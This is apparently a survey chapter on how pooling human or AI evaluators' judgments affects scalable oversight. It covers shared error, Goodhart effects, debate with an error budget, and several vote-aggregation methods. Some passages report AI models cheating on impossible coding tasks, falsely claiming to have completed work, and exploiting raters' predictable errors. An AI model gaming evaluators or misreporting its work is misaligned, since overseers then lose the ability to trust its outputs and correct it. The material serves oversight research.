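With one evaluator, the winner is mainly an output that this evaluator happened to overrate. Pooling many evaluators' judgments removes such personal errors and raises expected quality from about 1.0 to 1.8. Nine evaluators are enough for about three-quarters of that gain. But the expected shared error also rises from 1.0 to 1.8, because selection then acts only on quality and shared error. If there were no shared error, unlimited evaluators would find an output with an expected quality of 2.5.

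The same shared error does much less damage when evaluators score a fixed set of outputs. It averages zero, so the mean score of many unselected outputs is close to their mean quality. But if the developer trains the model until its typical output resembles the chosen one, the shared error averages 1.8, and an evaluation by the same panel will overstate the model's quality by that amount.

The balance also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. When they differ little, the evaluators' shared tastes largely determine which one wins. If quality had a variance of only 0.25, for example, the answer that unlimited evaluators rated best out of 100 would have an expected quality of 0.6 and an expected shared error of 2.2.

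### What disagreement reveals

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a developer cannot tell from the scores alone how much of a score is shared error. Their evaluators are AI models, but the mathematics is the same for people. If everyone gives an output three points, its quality could be 3 with no shared error, or 0 with a shared error of 3. Disagreement between evaluators measures only their personal errors, so a panel can disagree a great deal and still have a reliable average, or agree closely because everyone is making the same mistake.

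They also put a limit on the damage. If the error left after averaging has variance $v$ and large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution, then choosing the best-scored of $K$ outputs loses, on average, at most

$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

in quality compared with the best output available. This limit grows slowly, since going from 100 outputs to 10,000 raises it by only 41%. It is also very loose. In the example with unlimited evaluators, it allows a loss of 6.1, while the actual expected loss is 0.7. The guarantee extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved whatever the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail in full training, where the model itself changes.

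One experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five AI judges scored them. At least one of the 32 answers was right on about 37% of the 120 final test problems, but choosing by the judges' average score found a right answer on only 10%. That was 2.8 percentage points better than a typical single judge (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8). The average also overstated the quality of the chosen answers less than a typical single judge did. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so stronger models might give different results.

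Measuring shared error requires an outside standard, and that standard usually has errors of its own. Suppose a developer measures each evaluator's error by subtracting an expert's score from the evaluator's score. If the expert underrates an output, that mistake adds the same amount to every evaluator's measured error, which looks just like shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two experts can solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the evaluators' errors. The developer measures the evaluators' errors against each expert separately, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The experts' own errors cancel out in that calculation.

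Such independent standards are hard to find. The two AI models used as standards had a correlation with each other of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on the open-ended prompts, which have no answer key. The negative correlation means that the two models tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

### When extreme errors are common

In the example with normal errors, choosing from more outputs always raises expected quality. With unlimited evaluators, choosing from 1,000 outputs instead of 100 raises it from 1.8 to 2.3, and raises the shared error by the same amount. The gain in quality depends on extreme errors being as rare as extreme quality.

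Now suppose that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that has nothing to do with quality but adds ten points to every evaluator's score. A search through 100 outputs usually misses it, and the winner's expected quality is about 1.6. A search through 1,000 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one output with the trick, which will almost certainly win, so expected quality falls to about 1.0. Pooling is a good defence if different tricks work on different people, because a trick that fooled only one evaluator in nine would add just 1.1 points to the average.

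According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which doing so harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become rarer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation becomes first useless and then harmful as this tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

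*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and then raises the threshold. If quality has no upper limit, error is independent of quality, and large errors become rare fast enough, expected quality rises without limit. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, expected quality eventually falls back to that of an average output, because very high scores then almost always come from very large errors.

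Developers commonly penalise a model for straying from its earlier behaviour, as Stiennon and colleagues did with their Reddit summaries. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when evaluators' errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave exactly as before almost all the time and, very rarely, produce an output that the evaluators overrate enormously. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high, with hardly any penalty and no improvement in quality.

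Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and mostly found scores close to normally distributed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those models. But the experiment measured scores, not errors, and their optimistic results require errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably not the case in practice. They also point out that a score with an upper limit prevents the catastrophic case. The share of evaluators who accept an output has such a limit, 100%. But a wrong answer that everybody accepts also gets 100%, so an AI that can produce such answers cannot score higher by producing right ones.

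How errors correlate with quality can matter more than how heavy the tail of the error distribution is. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where large errors tend to occur on low-quality outputs. Optimising the score then drives quality towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Optimisation can also lower quality when errors are normally distributed. Suppose the shared error has twice the standard deviation of quality and a correlation of −0.6 with it. Evaluators might make such errors on legal answers that are easier to follow because they leave out complications. The best-scored of 100 answers then has an expected quality of −0.2 with one evaluator and −0.3 with unlimited evaluators. Both are worse than an answer picked at random, and pooling makes the choice slightly worse.

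### The dispute over label noise

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the most severe version of this worry in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Human raters, he wrote, make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best model of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, and gives higher scores to outputs that cause them. He concluded that an AI that perfectly learned and maximised people's ratings would kill them.

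One reply is that neural networks learn well from badly labelled data. It comes up in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, where one side argues that developers might teach an AI good conduct from examples, much as they have taught image generators to make good art. The evidence about labels comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, in which Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added many randomly labelled examples to the training data of image-recognition networks, then tested the networks against correct labels. With 100 random labels for every reliable one, a network still recognised more than 90% of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of photographs in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every reliable one.

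Pooling explains much of this result. A random label is sometimes right by chance, so of every 101 labels on images of a 7, about 11 were "7" and about 10 were each of the other digits. The right label was slightly more common than any wrong one, and the training set was large enough to make this small difference detectable. The same effect appears in List and Goodin's theorem on votes with more than two options.

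Rolnick and colleagues also tested patterned errors, in which one wrong digit was more common than the others. The networks performed well until the most common wrong label was about as likely as the right one. At that point the labels no longer show which digit is correct. The experiment did not test cases where a wrong label was the most common, which are the cases where shared error makes a vote give the wrong answer.

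The errors in the experiment could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, whereas human misconceptions depend on the particular question, as in the hearsay example. To test this with digits, a researcher could label most sevens correctly but label every seven with a crossbar as a one, then show the network a new crossed seven. A network trained only on those labels will presumably classify it as a one.

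The reply covers shared error only if something other than the labels leads the network to the truth. This could plausibly happen in two ways. A network that has already learned about the world from other data might find the true rule easier to learn than the evaluators' mistaken one. Or the mistakes might be too scattered to form a rule. Suppose the majority is wrong on 100 of 1,000 legal questions. If the mistakes have 100 unrelated causes, the network can fit those labels only by memorising them, which need not affect its answers to new questions. If they all come from one misconception about hearsay, the network can fit them with a single extra rule, which will carry over to new questions. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the errors being regular in this way, as widely shared misconceptions often are.

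Tests like Rolnick's also measure average accuracy on ordinary images, while training on ratings favours whatever scores highest. If a reward model is 99% accurate, but the 1% of outputs it misjudges are bad ones that it scores highest, a search through 100 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one of them.

Yudkowsky's conclusion concerns perfect learning and perfect maximisation, and actual training is far from either, so none of this establishes that the result would be lethal. There is more direct evidence for the narrower claim that training can reinforce raters' errors. In one experiment, training on human judgments made a model more convincing without making it more correct. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too agreeable.

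### Assuming a small fraction of errors

If nobody can tell which of the evaluators' answers are wrong, a supervision method could be designed to reach conclusions that do not depend on any small group of those answers. Geoffrey Irving of AISI proposed a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). His proposal uses debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. It is meant for large questions that break down into many small ones, which people can answer, but where asking all of them would be impractical. The debaters narrow the dispute to a few small questions, and people answer only those.

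Irving starts with a method that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. Pooling can bring people's answers closer to the second condition. To deal with the remaining errors, he assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, $\varepsilon$, but that we don't know which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose any set of questions up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace people's answer with his own. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that still holds when any fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers is wrong.

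If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and Alice's whole case rests on one kind of question that makes up 0.6% of the total, Bob can overrule those answers and win. If she has two separate arguments that rest on different kinds of question, each making up 0.6%, he can overrule only one of them. The variety of questions protects her in a way that asking more people the same question would not.

Bob's list of overruled questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it, with its memory reset each time, whether to overrule a particular question. The organisers can check that the copy stays within the limit by testing it on a random sample of questions. Irving acknowledges that the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and that he doesn't know how to fix this.

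The 1% limit also means little until somebody specifies which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters bring to them, which could be very different. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary legal questions depends on the purpose for which someone offers a remark, and that people get all of these wrong and everything else right, so their error rate is 0.1%. If the debaters learn to steer half their disputes towards such questions, the error rate in debates is 50%. As with choosing the best of 100 outputs, optimisation has selected for the cases where people's judgment is worst. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but Irving stresses that a low error rate on those questions would still be an assumption.

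The computer engineer Wei Dai replied to the post by asking how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$. Many of the questions that developers want people to answer have no known answers to check against. Even with an answer key, people would have to answer about 3,000 test questions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they are wrong on fewer than one in 1,000.

Dai also worried that Bob might have too much power. He imagined replacing the people with a device that can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of the device's answers about all possible programs bear on it. Bob could overrule all of those answers, even though the device never makes a mistake, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her case without it.

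Irving offered two ways to set $\varepsilon$. The first uses a larger team with more expertise and time, which can sometimes produce better answers. Comparing these with ordinary answers gives some idea of the error rate, but misses any error that the experts share with everyone else. The second is to raise $\varepsilon$ until the AI can no longer make progress on useful work, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing", and it bases the allowance on how large $\varepsilon$ can be before the AI stops being useful, not on how often people are wrong.

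### When AI systems write the research

Errors that reviewers share could be especially harmful in research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to ensure that AI systems act as people intend. Each generation of AI would help to judge whether the next is safe. They argue that the resulting safety assessments could be persuasive and badly wrong even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research requires judgments that have no clear standard and that people tend to get systematically wrong, such as how much a laboratory test of honesty shows about honesty elsewhere. Human research has this problem too, but they give four reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch errors in research done by AI.

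Training on human feedback puts optimisation pressure on the AI to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain are disproportionately the kind that reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that tests whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model. This error is easy to correct once somebody notices it, so a larger and more varied group of reviewers could help.

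Their third reason is that solutions for very capable AI may rest on concepts that people do not have, and more reviewers would not help if none of them could follow the argument. Finally, AI systems that share training data and internal parameters may produce research whose errors are more correlated than those of human researchers. Suppose that ten papers each report a finding that is twice as likely if a new model is safe as if it is not. If the papers are independent, together they multiply the odds that the model is safe by 1,024. If all ten depend on the same assumption, they may only double the odds. An assessment that treated them as independent could then be far too confident, even if each paper was correct when taken alone.

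These arguments are about future systems, and the evidence from current ones is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry about harder work, where there may be no safe way to discover mistakes by trial and error. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose false results that reviewers accepted, but a false assurance that an AI is safe might be discovered only after the developer has released the AI.

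## Ways of combining judgments other than a majority vote

A majority vote counts every evaluator equally and uses only the votes on the question at hand. Other rules also use how the same evaluators voted on other questions, how they expect other people to vote, or what each is known to be good at. This information can reduce random error more than counting votes does. It can correct a shared error only if it distinguishes the people who make it from those who don't.

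### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If some evaluators are better than others, their votes should count for more, but measuring how good they are seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records. Their method estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Applied to evaluators who accept or reject an AI's answers, it has four steps:

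1. Guess which answers are right, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate how often each evaluator accepted the "right" answers and rejected the "wrong" ones.
3. Use these rates to weight the votes, and calculate a new probability that each answer is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method works well when errors are random. Suppose three evaluators are each right 90% of the time, four are each right 60% of the time, and all seven err independently. A majority vote is right about 92% of the time. Over enough questions, the three more accurate evaluators agree with the consensus measurably more often, so the method gives each of the three more weight than the other four combined. The weighted vote is then right about 97% of the time.

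Suppose the four weaker evaluators share a misconception about the hearsay rule. The seven evaluators judge 100 legal answers by an AI, of which 50 are correct, 20 contain ordinary mistakes, and 30 misapply the hearsay rule as in the Arthur example. On the other 70 answers, each evaluator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The three careful evaluators are also right 90% of the time on the 30 hearsay answers, but the four misled evaluators accept all 30.

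The majority accepts the 50 right answers and the 30 wrong hearsay answers, and rejects the other 20, apart from a rare slip. The method therefore begins with 80 answers marked right and 20 marked wrong. Measured against those guesses, the misled evaluators look better than the careful ones:

| | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful evaluator, estimated | 60% | 90% |
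| Careful evaluator, actual | 90% | 90% |
| Misled evaluator, estimated | 94% | 90% |
| Misled evaluator, actual | 90% | 36% |

The careful evaluators' 27 or so correct rejections of hearsay answers now count as false alarms. In step 3, the method takes the estimated odds that any answer is right, 80 to 20, and multiplies them by how much more often each vote occurs on right answers than on wrong ones. For a hearsay answer that all four misled evaluators accept and all three careful ones reject, this gives

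$$\frac{80}{20}\times\left(\frac{75/80}{2/20}\right)^{4}\times\left(\frac{32/80}{18/20}\right)^{3}\approx 2{,}700.$$

The method has turned a vote of four to three into odds of 2,700 to 1 in favour of a wrong answer. It stops there because further rounds hardly change the guesses. Starting from a different guess would not reliably help, because under the method's assumption that errors are independent, the mistaken error rates make this record of votes far more probable than the true error rates do.

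The method can correct a shared error if the people who make it are also careless elsewhere. If the set contained only one hearsay answer, and the misled evaluators were right just 60% of the time on everything else, their low weights would let the careful three outvote them. But the method can fail if the people who are wrong about hearsay are careful and well informed on other questions.

*SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2024) tested Dawid and Skene's method on panels of up to ten small language models. The models judged whether an answer was correct in two tasks, and predicted which of two chatbot replies people had preferred in a third. The method beat majority voting on all three. So did the paper's new method, also called SkillAggregation, which uses another small language model to read each question and help estimate the right verdict. One version also lets a judge's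 estimated skill vary with the question, so that a model could count for more on programming than on history. This would not help with the hearsay answers, because the misled evaluators form the majority on exactly those questions and the method would rate them as more skilled there.

Like Dawid and Skene's method, SkillAggregation assumes that judges err independently of one another on a given question with a given true answer. Sun and colleagues describe it as needing no answer key, but they used 250 labelled examples per task to choose among versions of the trained model. On two of the tasks, they also used some labelled examples to remove judges that did no better than guessing, which helped to ensure that most of the judges were better than chance.

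### The answer that is more popular than people predict

People who know an unusual fact often also know that most others don't. To make use of this, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose asking each person for their answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

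The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people say yes in the actual world and 90% would say yes in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. Everyone knows these two percentages but not which world they live in, so their predictions of the yes vote will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" wins.

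We can work out the predictions if we also assume that people consider both worlds equally likely beforehand. Someone who believes Philadelphia is the capital takes their own belief as evidence and puts the chance of the Philadelphia world at $0.9/(0.9+0.6)=60\%$. They predict a yes vote of $0.6\times90\%+0.4\times60\%=78\%$. Someone who votes no puts that chance at 20% and predicts a 66% yes vote. With 60% of people voting yes, the average prediction is about 73%, well above the actual vote.

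Weighting votes by confidence would not replace asking people to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues describe two questions on which two-thirds of people vote yes with 67% confidence and one-third vote no with 83% confidence. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. But people's predictions of the yes vote differ, averaging about 81% on the first question and 42% on the second, while the actual yes vote is 67% on both.

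On 490 test items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 of those items where people also reported their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than a rule that picks the answer whose supporters are most confident, though that difference could easily have been due to chance.

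The gains varied with the subject. On questions about US state capitals, answered by three groups of students and other university members, the rule cut errors by 48%. On 80 general knowledge questions answered by 39 online workers, it cut them by only 14%. The average prediction for most of those questions was close to an even split, so there were few cases where the rule could overturn the majority. In the other tests, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant, and gallery professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of modern artworks.

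The art test shows how a vote can strengthen a shared error. Most artworks are cheap, and everyone knows it, so people are reluctant to call any particular work expensive. Shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each voter had already allowed for the rarity of expensive art, so the vote counted that information repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule removed this bias. Because people had predicted few votes for "expensive", the rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

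Prelec and colleagues prove that, for ideal voters, the rule always selects the best answer given the available evidence. It can still be wrong if the evidence is misleading, and it requires that some people know the truth and expect to be outvoted. The nine evaluators voted seven to two to accept the AI's answer about Arthur. If the seven predict that 95% will accept it, and the two dissenters recognise a popular misconception and predict 80%, the average prediction is about 92%. Only 78% actually accept it, so "reject" is more popular than predicted and the rule correctly selects it. If all nine had accepted the answer, the rule could not have caught the error whatever they predicted, because an option with no votes cannot exceed its predicted share.

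The rule can also overturn correct majority verdicts. Suppose evaluators expect 95% of their colleagues to accept a sound answer, but 10% reject it through inattention. Only 90% then accept it, which is less than predicted, so a large panel using the rule would reject almost every right answer. Ideal voters would know how often their colleagues slip and allow for it in their predictions. Evaluators of an AI that is nearly always right may well expect closer agreement than they get, so how often the rule rejects correct answers needs checking before anyone uses it on such a system. The 2017 tests covered facts, lesions and art prices, but not AI outputs.

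### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

A voter can help a favored option win by predicting that few people will choose it. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying voters using the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that reward honest reports by comparing people's reports with each other, so nobody needs to know the right answer.

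Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question, and another model, which may be much weaker, acts as the "expert". The expert estimates how likely it is that model $t$ would give the answer it gave, $A_t$, first without help and then after reading model $s$'s answer, $A_s$. Model $s$ earns

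$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t).$$

If reading the answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, model $s$ gains 0.92 points, and if it lowers the estimate to 10%, model $s$ loses 0.69. The models take turns in each role, and their scores are added up. The method assumes that a well-informed answer helps predict other answers, including mistaken ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

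A theorem shows that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are related, no participant in this method can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives participants a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues consider the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic, and prove that the result holds approximately without it if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same varied population.

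But honesty here means reporting what one believes. A participant who sincerely thinks that hearsay covers anything said outside court is being honest when it accepts the wrong answer about Arthur, and its answer will help predict the answers of others who share this belief. Under the theorem, it has no reason to change its mind. Peer prediction therefore mainly protects against deception, and it reduces shared error only where better-informed answers receive higher rewards.

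In their main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million. The answers came from four copies of one model, and only one had instructions to deceive, so honest participants were in the majority.

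When deceivers made up half the group or more, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones with a 7-billion-parameter expert. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed when deceivers outnumbered honest participants three to one. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups made up of different kinds of models, to check that the method did not merely reward similarity to the majority, and it still worked.

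A weaker expert often did better than a stronger one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't work out the answer alone has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 when the expert had half a billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Low correlations are normal for this kind of comparison, but a negative one means right answers tended to score worse than wrong ones.

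The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, so a developer who trained a model on the general knowledge scores might be rewarding the less accurate answers. Qiu and colleagues advise choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers, which would also reveal this kind of problem if the set covered the relevant subjects.

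### Asking specialists what an answer is not

A cardiologist who cannot identify a rare disease may still be sure that it is not a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* turns such judgments into an estimate of an AI's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Each question has $M$ options, with one specialist for each option. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. Because the specialist is picked at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out.

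Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, and $u$ the share of these "no" cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the $M-1$ wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability $(M-2)/(M-1)$. Therefore

$$u=a+(1-a)\,\frac{M-2}{M-1}=\frac{a+M-2}{M-1},$$

and solving for $a$ gives

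$$a=(M-1)\,u-(M-2).$$

If an AI avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is $3\times0.9-2=70\%$. The estimate is below 90% because an AI that was always wrong would still avoid the ruled-out option two-thirds of the time.

Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the estimate needs $1+(M-2)/a$ times as many questions to be as precise as an estimate from full answers, where $M$ is the number of options and $a$ is the accuracy. That is about 4 times as many for four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many for 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

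In one test, the researchers evaluated a small OpenAI model on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Using ruled-out options for 300 questions, they estimated the model's accuracy at 77% on average, compared with 78% using all the known answers, but the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12 points. Across five tests, estimates that combined ruled-out options with 300 or fewer full answers differed from the reference accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points for estimates from the full answers alone.

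The same labels can guide the design of an AI system. Two programs searched for good sequences of model calls and scored each sequence by how well it avoided ruled-out options. The resulting systems beat several designed by hand on science, mathematics and medical questions. The researchers tried the score with and without the correction for chance and reported whichever did better, which may slightly overstate the result. On the science questions, the system found by one program scored 47.2% without the correction and 42.4% with it.

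The researchers generated the labels from known answers, without human specialists. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic and show that such labels can be useful, but they don't show that real specialists would supply them reliably.

The estimate also depends heavily on which wrong options people rule out. For example, an AI might be right on 70% of four-option questions. If people always ruled out the most tempting wrong option, and the AI chose that option whenever it was wrong, $u$ would be 70% and the estimated accuracy only 10%. If people always ruled out an absurd option that the AI never chose, the estimate would be 100%. Assigning specialists at random prevents both errors, as long as they answer the question they are given and do not volunteer another option.

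Random assignment does not protect against errors that a specialist shares with the AI. If the AI wrongly diagnoses a heart condition and the cardiologist makes the same mistake, the cardiologist says "yes" and the wrong answer is recorded as correct. If the specialists are reliable and the AI answers a four-option question wrongly, the specialist on the AI's choice will rule it out and the specialist on the correct option will confirm it. Asking one of the four specialists at random therefore exposes the error half the time, and asking all four always exposes it. The method suits tasks that no one person can judge alone but a group can, because its members know different things. Nine laypeople judging the Arthur question do not have different areas of expertise to combine.

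### Agreement and outside information

Afrin and Shihab showed that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, and the same is true of votes. In the earlier example of seven evaluators, if the 30 hearsay answers had been right after all, the four evaluators who accepted them would be the careful ones, and the three who mostly rejected them would share a misconception. The recorded votes would be unchanged. A rule that uses only votes must therefore give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

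People's predictions of how others will vote can distinguish the two cases, but only if those who are right have a better idea of what everyone else thinks. If both groups know about the dispute and expect the same split, their predictions are identical too. Partitioned supervision relies on knowing who is competent on which subject, which the votes do not show.

The most direct source of outside information is a set of test questions with known answers, mixed in with the real work. Buyers of crowd labels already use such questions to find workers who click at random, and the results can also be used to weight votes. If the developer in the hearsay example tests the seven evaluators on a large set of questions with the same mixture of answers as the real work, the developer learns the error rates in the table above. When votes are weighted by those rates, the panel rejects a wrong hearsay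 answer whenever at least two of the three careful evaluators reject it. The weighted vote catches about 29 of the 30 wrong hearsay answers, while a majority vote catches none.

Weighting evaluators by their test scores works only if the test includes the kind of mistake that people share, and the developer may not know what that is. If the developer tests evaluators only on answers like the other 70, all seven score 90% and get equal weights, and the panel accepts all 30 wrong answers again.

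| Rule | Information beyond the votes on one question | When it can correct a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | The same evaluators' votes on other questions | The people who make the error are also less reliable elsewhere |
| Surprisingly popular answer | Predictions of other people's votes | Some people know the truth and expect to be outvoted |
| Peer prediction | How well each answer predicts the others | Better-informed answers are better predictors, even of mistaken ones |
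| Partitioned supervision | Who is competent on which option | Specialists are reliable in their own fields |
| Weighting by test questions | Known answers to some questions | The test includes the same kind of error |

Known answers become harder to find as the AI improves. For work that no expert can judge, a developer can still take output believed to be sound, insert a mistake, and see which evaluators notice it. This measures how well evaluators find the mistakes a developer thinks to insert, which may not resemble those a more capable system makes.

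## Experiments with lay crowds on questions that experts can settle

When experts can answer a question, researchers can measure how well pooling works by comparing a lay crowd's answers with the experts'. In the most successful experiments, a handful of untrained people did about as well as one expert. Other experiments show where pooling stops working, and what happens when members of the crowd see or discuss each other's answers.

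### How many laypeople equal one expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. The researchers collected ten answers for every item. In one task, which cost two dollars for 7,000 ratings, workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive they were.

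Snow and colleagues measured agreement because there is no answer key for how much fear a headline expresses. Six experts had rated the same headlines as the workers. The researchers correlated each expert's ratings with the average of the other five, and the workers' ratings with averages of five experts. Across the six emotions, the average correlation was 0.58 for a single expert and 0.42 for a single worker. On average, it took the combined ratings of four workers to match one expert, but the number varied from one type of rating to another.

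| Rating | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Negative or positive | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | More than 10 |

Two workers could match an expert on anger partly because the experts agreed little with each other. On fear, where the experts agreed much more, ten workers fell just short of matching an expert. The formula for averaging correlated scores suggests that about 15 would have been enough.

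Other tasks had an answer key. Workers read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, and the majority of ten matched the key 89.7% of the time. Experts had agreed with each other on 91% of items in one part of the same collection and 96% in another. In another task, workers read 177 passages containing the word "president" and decided whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or another country's president. The majority differed from the key on only one passage, about an Egyptian president's visit to Libya. The key wrongly labelled him the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers rejected that label.

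Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion ratings of new headlines. For five of the seven ratings, the program did better on average when trained on one worker's label per headline than when trained on one expert's labels. The researchers suggest that every labeller has a personal bias, and that the workers' biases partly cancelled because several workers contributed to each set of labels. A reward model trained on many people's ratings should benefit in the same way.

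Checking the news is harder than rating headlines for emotion. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Each person rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines, which took about 36 seconds per article. Half also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

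The fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62, and only 0.56 on political articles. When they had to call each article true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell, all three agreed on just 49% of articles.

Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When people saw the publisher, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly different from 0.62. With 22 people the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly higher. When people did not see the publisher, it took 12 of them to do about as well as the group of eight.

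This comparison slightly favours the crowd. The 0.62 measures agreement between individual fact-checkers, while the crowd's figures measure its agreement with the average of three fact-checkers, which contains less random error. A rough correction lowers the crowd's 0.66 to about 0.57, so 22 laypeople probably agreed with a typical fact-checker a little less than another fact-checker would. That is still a good result, given that the laypeople had read only a headline and a few lines.

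When most of the fact-checkers called one article true but not another, a group of 26 people who saw the publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. When the crowd had to sort articles into true and not true, it was right on about 83% of those where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the rest.

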